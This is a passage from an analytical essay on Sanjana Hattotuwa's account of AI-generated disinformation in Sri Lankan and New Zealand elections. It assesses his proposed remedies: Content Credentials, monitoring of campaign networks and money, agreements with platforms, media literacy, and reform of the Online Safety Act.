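The best reply from Hattotuwa's position is that the sceptics measure the wrong thing. A fake can hurt someone without changing any votes, even if few people see it. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl harms her once her classmates see it, even if hardly anyone else in the country does.

Gamage and colleagues' South Asian workshops support this reply. Participants described deepfakes that disproportionately targeted women and marginalised communities, and said that victims could not get help from the institutions meant to provide it. They also said that platforms consistently failed to moderate South Asian languages, which matches Hattotuwa's complaint about Sinhala. These problems concern who is harmed and who can get a fake removed, so they would remain serious even if there were few fakes.

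The sceptics largely agree. Simon, Altay and Mercier named non-consensual pornography as a real harm of generative AI, one that falls disproportionately on women, and worried that speculation about misinformation would distract people from it. How far this abuse damages democracy as well as its victims remains in dispute. It damages democracy if it drives women out of politics, as it nearly drove out the young Sri Lankan whose boyfriend posted a fake picture of her, but the workshops did not measure how often that happens.

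### New Zealand's 2026 election

By 2026, New Zealand had some of the cheaply made fakes that commentators had expected three years earlier. In February, *Fake NZ news page flooding Facebook with AI images* (Dirga, 2026) described "NZ Daily Hub", the latest in a series of Facebook pages posing as local news outlets. The page took real reporting from credible outlets and added misleading AI-generated pictures. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, authorities in the Gisborne region warned residents about similar pages, which were inventing material about local emergencies.

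Politicians became targets too. In August, *Disinformation operation targets Chris Hipkins ahead of election* (Elmas, 2026) examined a page with a Turkish name whose managers were in Vietnam and Canada. It posted almost only invented stories about Hipkins, the opposition leader. They claimed that he was suing the public broadcaster for NZ$250 million, that he had a Netflix series, that his fiancée had just had twins and, on 22 August, that he was dead. OpenAI's verification tool showed that several of the pictures were AI-generated.

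Krewel's 2023 method would have missed this page because no party or leader ran it. Her 2026 study again covers parties and their leaders. Victoria University of Wellington's *Election vibes and jibes* (2026) reports the results of the study's first week, in which the team analysed the tone and topics of 544 posts.

The Hipkins page shows that strangers overseas can now fake a politician's life every day at little cost, much as Hattotuwa said. It is less clear that they wanted to influence the election. At least one post led to a spam website, and such sites usually make money from visitors. Some posts drew thousands of views, a small audience in a country of more than five million people.

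Lagonsin (2026), in *Young people say AI is eroding trust online, report finds*, describes discussions with 28 young New Zealanders, many of whom found it harder to trust what they saw online because of AI. The group was small, and the research recorded what they said about themselves rather than testing what they believed. The findings fit Hattotuwa's account but cannot show how common this distrust is.

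Harassment during the campaign is better documented, though most of the evidence concerns ordinary comments rather than AI. News Wire's *One in three comments to NZ election candidates was abusive* (2026), which the site labels as written by AI, reports figures from Areto Labs, a company that sells a filter for abusive comments. The filter hid 32 per cent of 144,475 comments on 34 candidate and campaign accounts. It classed 5.1 per cent of the comments to women as extreme, against 2.4 per cent of those to men. The figures may not represent all candidates, because the accounts' owners had chosen to use the filter and set their own thresholds, but they show that people can produce abuse on a large scale without AI.

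The 2026 election result was close enough for even a small effect on voters to matter. The morning after the vote, with more than 95 per cent of ordinary votes counted, the governing parties had almost exactly half of them (Manhire, 2026, *Who won the 2026 election?*). But a fake can change a result only if it moves more voters one way than the other, and it is hard to say which way invented twins or a false report of Hipkins's death would move anyone.

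## What does he propose, and would it work?

Hattotuwa has set out his remedies piecemeal, in interviews, articles and talks. Few of them deal only with generative AI. Most would expose the people and money behind a disinformation campaign, whatever tools it uses.

### Content Credentials

The proposal that deals most directly with synthetic media, adopting Content Credentials, is probably Hattotuwa's. In the August 2025 Sunday Times article, Hassan suggests that newsrooms, charities and government bodies use the standard, but doesn't attribute the suggestion to anyone. Hassan begins the next paragraph with "Secondly" and credits Hattotuwa with another measure, which implies that the first was also his.

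Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records a few statements about the picture, such as the time, the place and the device. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that would change if anyone altered the picture. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes this as binding the statements to the image.

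When an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds another signed record, called a manifest, that lists the crop. According to Infosys, an Indian technology company, the file keeps every manifest added to it, and the latest is the active one. An image generator can also add a manifest recording that AI made the picture.

A reader who wants to check the picture opens it in software that reads manifests. The software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers. If the hashes match and the signer is on the list, the reader sees who signed the file and what they did to it. Adobe (2024) compares this display to a nutrition label.

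A valid credential shows that a known signer made certain statements about a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that its caption is true. Credentials could still have helped after Cyclone Ditwah, when people passed off old foreign flood videos as Sri Lankan, because a signed date and place would have shown that the videos were old and foreign.

But the manifests are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file with no manifest, and a platform may discard the manifest when it compresses an upload. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists this stripping and forgery among the standard's technical hurdles. Publishers can keep a copy of the manifest online with a thumbnail of the picture, so that software can match a stripped picture to its manifest. This works only if the picture had a manifest to begin with and someone looks for it.

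Many files never get a credential, because the technology is opt-in and forgers will not use it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, made the same point about voluntary labelling in Australian elections. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing credential. The genuine photograph of the dead family in Gampola and a fake version of it would probably both have reached people without one. The standards show that someone has used generative AI only if the tool recorded it and the record survived, although Hassan's article says they show this "clearly".

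An honest label at the source may not reach the audience either. The University of Waikato's *Playing politics with AI* describes how the New Zealand party ACT illustrated an Instagram post about interest rates with an AI-generated image of a Māori couple from Adobe's stock collection. Adobe is one of the main companies behind Content Credentials, yet critics complained that ACT had not been transparent.

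Credentials are better at helping honest publishers prove their work is authentic than at catching liars. This helps against the liar's dividend, because a politician will find it harder to dismiss a signed recording of a bribe as fake. But if viewers come to expect a credential, they may distrust witnesses who have cheap phones or are afraid to identify themselves.

Verité Research, a Sri Lankan think tank, promotes a simpler method called Trace-it, in which readers trace an item back to the publisher's own pages. This would have worked well against posts in July 2024 that cited a supposed European Union survey of the presidential race, because anyone who looked for the survey on the EU's pages would have found nothing. The method doesn't help with a photograph from a passer-by, who has no official page.

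### Exposing networks and money

In the February 2026 interview with Samaraweera, Hattotuwa said Sri Lanka's Election Commission needed a digital monitoring unit whose analysts would track content, proxy networks and unreported spending in real time. The commission issued its first social media guidelines in 2024, but he said page administrators ignored them and the commission lacked the skills to check. He was harsher during the campaign, when he called the commission's media guidelines "terrible" in Global Voices' *Digital partisans* (2024) and said they guaranteed more digital propaganda, including AI-generated content.

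A monitoring unit could find coordinated pages as he does, by comparing the wording and timing of posts. It could then ask the pages' administrators to say who had paid them, and compare their answers with each campaign's declared spending.

That comparison requires a change in the law. Hattotuwa wants the definition of campaign spending to include coordinated posts paid for in cash. He also wants nominally independent campaigns to report what they spend.

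The proposal is weakest against cash payments. An administrator paid in cash to post copied text can say that he simply agreed with it, and there will be no bank transfer to prove otherwise. The unit would need powers to question people and inspect accounts, or a witness from inside the campaign. It would also need public trust, but Hattotuwa says that many Sri Lankans distrust the commission. That distrust would grow if the unit mostly exposed the opposition's networks.

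Text messages should be easier to police, because telephone companies keep records of them. Hattotuwa says that one campaign in 2024 sent messages without consent to all 27.6 million registered mobile numbers, which outnumber the country's people. He thinks the Data Protection Authority could prevent a repeat by rigorously enforcing existing law.

Sri Lanka has taken some first steps. The EU co-funds a project by Democracy Reporting International and Factum, a Sri Lankan think tank, that aims to strengthen the commission's technical expertise. A parliamentary committee is reviewing the election laws and invited the public to submit proposals by 15 July 2026, according to The Island's *Public invited to submit proposals on election law reforms* (2026).

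### Agreements with platforms

Hattotuwa wants Sri Lanka to sign formal agreements with Meta. These would keep the two sides in contact throughout an election and extend transparency rules from advertisements to coordinated ordinary posts. He offers models from three countries:

- **Mexico** has a memorandum of understanding with Facebook on flagging content during elections. Journalists and civic groups with real technical skills take part in fact-checking.
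- **Estonia** coordinates its electoral body, the platforms and private technical firms, on the view that no single institution can deal with the problem alone.
- **Panama** has a Digital Ethical Pact, which encourages citizens to commit to sharing information responsibly.

He gives no evidence of how well any of these worked. A pledge like Panama's might make ordinary users more careful, but an administrator who takes cash for propaganda is unlikely to keep it. The other two models depend on what the platforms will agree to, and Sri Lanka has little leverage over them. Charuka Damunupola, an engineer at the country's computer emergency team, told Hassan that Sri Lanka often cannot enforce its laws against platforms based abroad.

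Better contact with the platforms does not guarantee that they will act, either. In 2024, trusted organisations in Sri Lanka could already report harmful posts directly to the platforms, whose response and removal rates for such reports ranged from 19.7 to 83.6 per cent, according to a UN Sri Lanka bulletin.

In his article for ICIP, Hattotuwa also asked for changes to the platforms. He wants algorithms to favour constructive dialogue over engagement, and companies to spend as much on moderation in poorer countries as in rich ones, including on staff who speak local languages. He also wants "circuit-breakers" that slow the spread of false and inflammatory posts during a sudden crisis.

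A circuit-breaker might, for example, stop people from forwarding a post for an hour once it began to spread unusually fast. That could have slowed the false rumour about a cracking dam during Cyclone Ditwah. It would also have delayed a true warning, unless the company had Sinhala-speaking staff working at night who could tell the two apart.

### Teaching journalists and the public

Hattotuwa complains that civic groups talk about "disinformation", "bots" and "fake news" without understanding how campaigns operate. He told Samaraweera that these groups should learn to track and document influence operations, and that journalists and watchdogs need the skills to analyse how content spreads, identify networks and understand who pays for them. These skills require specialist training, and even trained reporters have lacked the data to map a whole network since CrowdTangle closed.

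He also proposes teaching the public, though in less detail. In the ICIP article, he argued that digital media literacy should be a priority in public education, "from children to adults".

His own theory suggests such lessons have limits. If limbic engagement makes people share before they reason, they may not stop to use what they have learned. B2B News (2026), a New Zealand business site, describes a January 2026 study that suggests manipulated images can influence people even when they know the images are artificial. The site takes this as a reason for more media literacy, but it is also a reason to doubt that literacy or labels will be enough.

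Lessons can also teach people to doubt too much. Students who practise only on fakes may learn to call everything fake, so they should also practise confirming that pictures are genuine, as Fact Crescendo did with the Gampola photograph.

### Regulation and political speech

In April 2023, 1News described Hattotuwa as one of those urging New Zealand's policymakers to put checks on generative AI early and swiftly. In the remarks it quoted, he asked why companies were developing the tools without "any kind of ethical guardrail", but he did not propose a particular law.

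By February 2026, he was warning against regulating content during elections. He told Samaraweera that this was "risky and counterproductive", because authorities could easily misuse the power to decide which political speech was acceptable.

These positions are compatible if the law regulates tools and money but not opinions. A government can require a company to test an image generator before releasing it, or require a party to declare what it paid a gossip page. Neither rule requires an official to decide whether a political statement is true.

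Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act is an example of what he fears. The *Online Safety Bill* (2023) proposed a commission to oversee online safety, a ban on communicating certain statements of fact, and measures against inauthentic accounts. Parliament passed it in early 2024. The International Commission of Jurists objects to the new commission's broad powers, and to the vague offences, disproportionate punishments and weak judicial oversight.

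GlobalDev credits Hattotuwa with official submissions to the Sri Lankan and New Zealand legislatures. In *Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act*, a March 2025 article, Hattotuwa (2025) set out detailed objections to the Act and called it one of the most sweeping threats to free expression and privacy anywhere. He said the government had promoted it as protection for women and children, but that nobody had used it to protect either. In January 2025, a leading media company had instead used it against a smaller online outlet.

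His reforms draw on a framework from the Global Network Initiative, an organisation that promotes human rights in the technology industry. He would replace the broad category of "false statements" with precisely defined harms and require proof of actual or imminent harm. Platforms currently have 24 hours to remove prohibited content. He would keep immediate removal for clearly illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, and allow more time and a right of appeal for other content. Platforms could also label a post or show it to fewer people instead of deleting it. Investigators would need a judge's warrant to see users' data, and the law would protect encryption and anonymity.

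Some of his other proposals are harder to reconcile with this. Hassan reports that he wanted an independent body, "ideally" government-led, to regulate AI-generated content and handle complaints from the public. Five months earlier, he had asked for an oversight body independent of government, with members from civic groups, industry, universities, the legal profession and the state. Hassan was paraphrasing, and Hattotuwa may have meant that the government should set up the body and then let it operate independently. But a body that regulates AI-generated content during an election will have to rule on political satire, and those rulings matter much more if ministers control the body.

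The Mexican model raises a similar problem. When an electoral authority flags a post to Facebook, an official has already judged the speech, even if the company makes the final decision. The Lowy Institute suggested letting Australian voters report suspected deepfakes to a programme led by someone other than the electoral commission. Sri Lanka could divide the work in a similar way, with the commission tracking campaign money and someone else reviewing suspected deepfakes.

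His campaign to expose hidden networks can also conflict with his defence of anonymity. A person who runs a page under a false name may be a hired propagandist or a Tamil activist who fears the police. Hattotuwa wrote that within a week or two of the Act's passage, Tamil activists in the north and east described a chilling effect on what people posted about war crimes and enforced disappearances. Unlike a general ban on inauthentic accounts, a rule that applies only when a campaign pays for a post would protect most such activists.

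The first arrest under the Act, in February 2024, shows how similar its aim can be to Hattotuwa's. According to the ICJ, the authorities accused a suspect of running online smear campaigns against the government on a politician's instructions. Hattotuwa would require politicians to tell the public when they direct such campaigns, whereas the Act let the police arrest a government critic.

In June 2026, President Dissanayake said that his government would not implement the Online Safety Act and would write a replacement (Lanka Newspapers, *President Dissanayake Confirms Online Safety Act to Be Scrapped*, 2026). By November, civic groups and opposition politicians were resisting the new online safety bill too (Lanka Newspapers, *Opposition Grows Against Proposed PST and Online Safety Legislation in Sri Lanka*, 2026). Hattotuwa raised concerns about civil liberties and AI in several of the government's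 new laws in an interview for Daily FT's *Concerns on civil liberties, digitalisation, and AI*.

### Who has to label AI content?

The European Union has the most detailed rules of the three most relevant jurisdictions. Its AI Act requires companies to ensure their generators mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it, with lighter requirements for obvious satire and art. The disclosure duty does not cover purely personal use. These rules began to apply in August 2026.

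Since October 2025, a separate EU law has required paid political messages to name their sponsor, which resembles what Hattotuwa wants for hired gossip pages. But Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which gives parties more reason to pay such pages without disclosing it.

New Zealand had no rule requiring parties to disclose AI in election advertisements when Victoria University of Wellington's *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ’s rules aren’t ready* (2026) appeared in March. B2B News explains that the country's general election law does require advertisements to name their promoter, limits spending, and sets consent rules for material that refers to candidates or parties. These rules suit parties, which are easy to identify, but are much less useful against the bogus news sites that posted deepfake videos of New Zealand politicians meeting at Waitangi.

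As of November 2025, Sri Lanka had no law on AI or deepfakes, and so no specific duty to label them. A legal committee was then working on a policy paper about regulating AI. Romesh Ranawana, who had chaired the government's AI advisory committee, told Hassan that most of its recommendations would amend existing laws rather than create a separate AI law.

### What AI can do for peace

Hattotuwa also sees AI as part of the remedy. Hassan reports that Hattotuwa praised its uses in medicine, environmental science and the study of lost scripts. In an April 2025 blog post, he welcomed Sinhala support in Google's NotebookLM, calling the tool "even more magical" than before. NotebookLM answers questions about documents a user uploads and can turn them into a podcast. The post's title refers to the "redistribution" of intellectual capital from English to Sinhala and Tamil.

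In a June 2025 talk in Bangkok, Hattotuwa explained where he thinks such tools help. He cited drones that detect landmines with 95 per cent accuracy, 50 times faster than traditional methods, and satellites that can find underground water in places where people fight over it. He argued that AI can find patterns and process far more information than people can, but cannot replace local knowledge. A system might correctly predict violence between two groups, he said, without understanding why an insult that means nothing to outsiders reminds one of them of centuries of humiliation.

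He therefore called for "technological humility", meaning that people should treat AI systems as tools and make decisions about trust, risk and justice themselves. He also wanted communities affected by a conflict to help design, develop and deploy the systems, instead of receiving finished products from Silicon Valley or Geneva. He warned that governments can repurpose peace technology for oppression, as China did with facial recognition in Xinjiang.

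He was also sceptical of plans to use AI to help people resist dictators. His blog post *The perils of AI utopianism* criticises a proposal for "ChatMLK", a digital adviser that would draw on the literature of nonviolent resistance to guide activists.

Community-led design is hard to carry out because a war divides the people it affects. Sinhalese and Tamil families, for example, may want opposite things from a system that records wartime deaths. Someone has to decide who speaks for each community, and Hattotuwa raises that question in his talk but doesn't answer it.

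His own experience shows how little software can do without political will. In 2002, he was the chief architect of a system that supported Sri Lanka's peace negotiations. It let people exchange encrypted messages in several languages and gathered views from the diaspora and the negotiating parties. The talks failed anyway, and the war went on for years.
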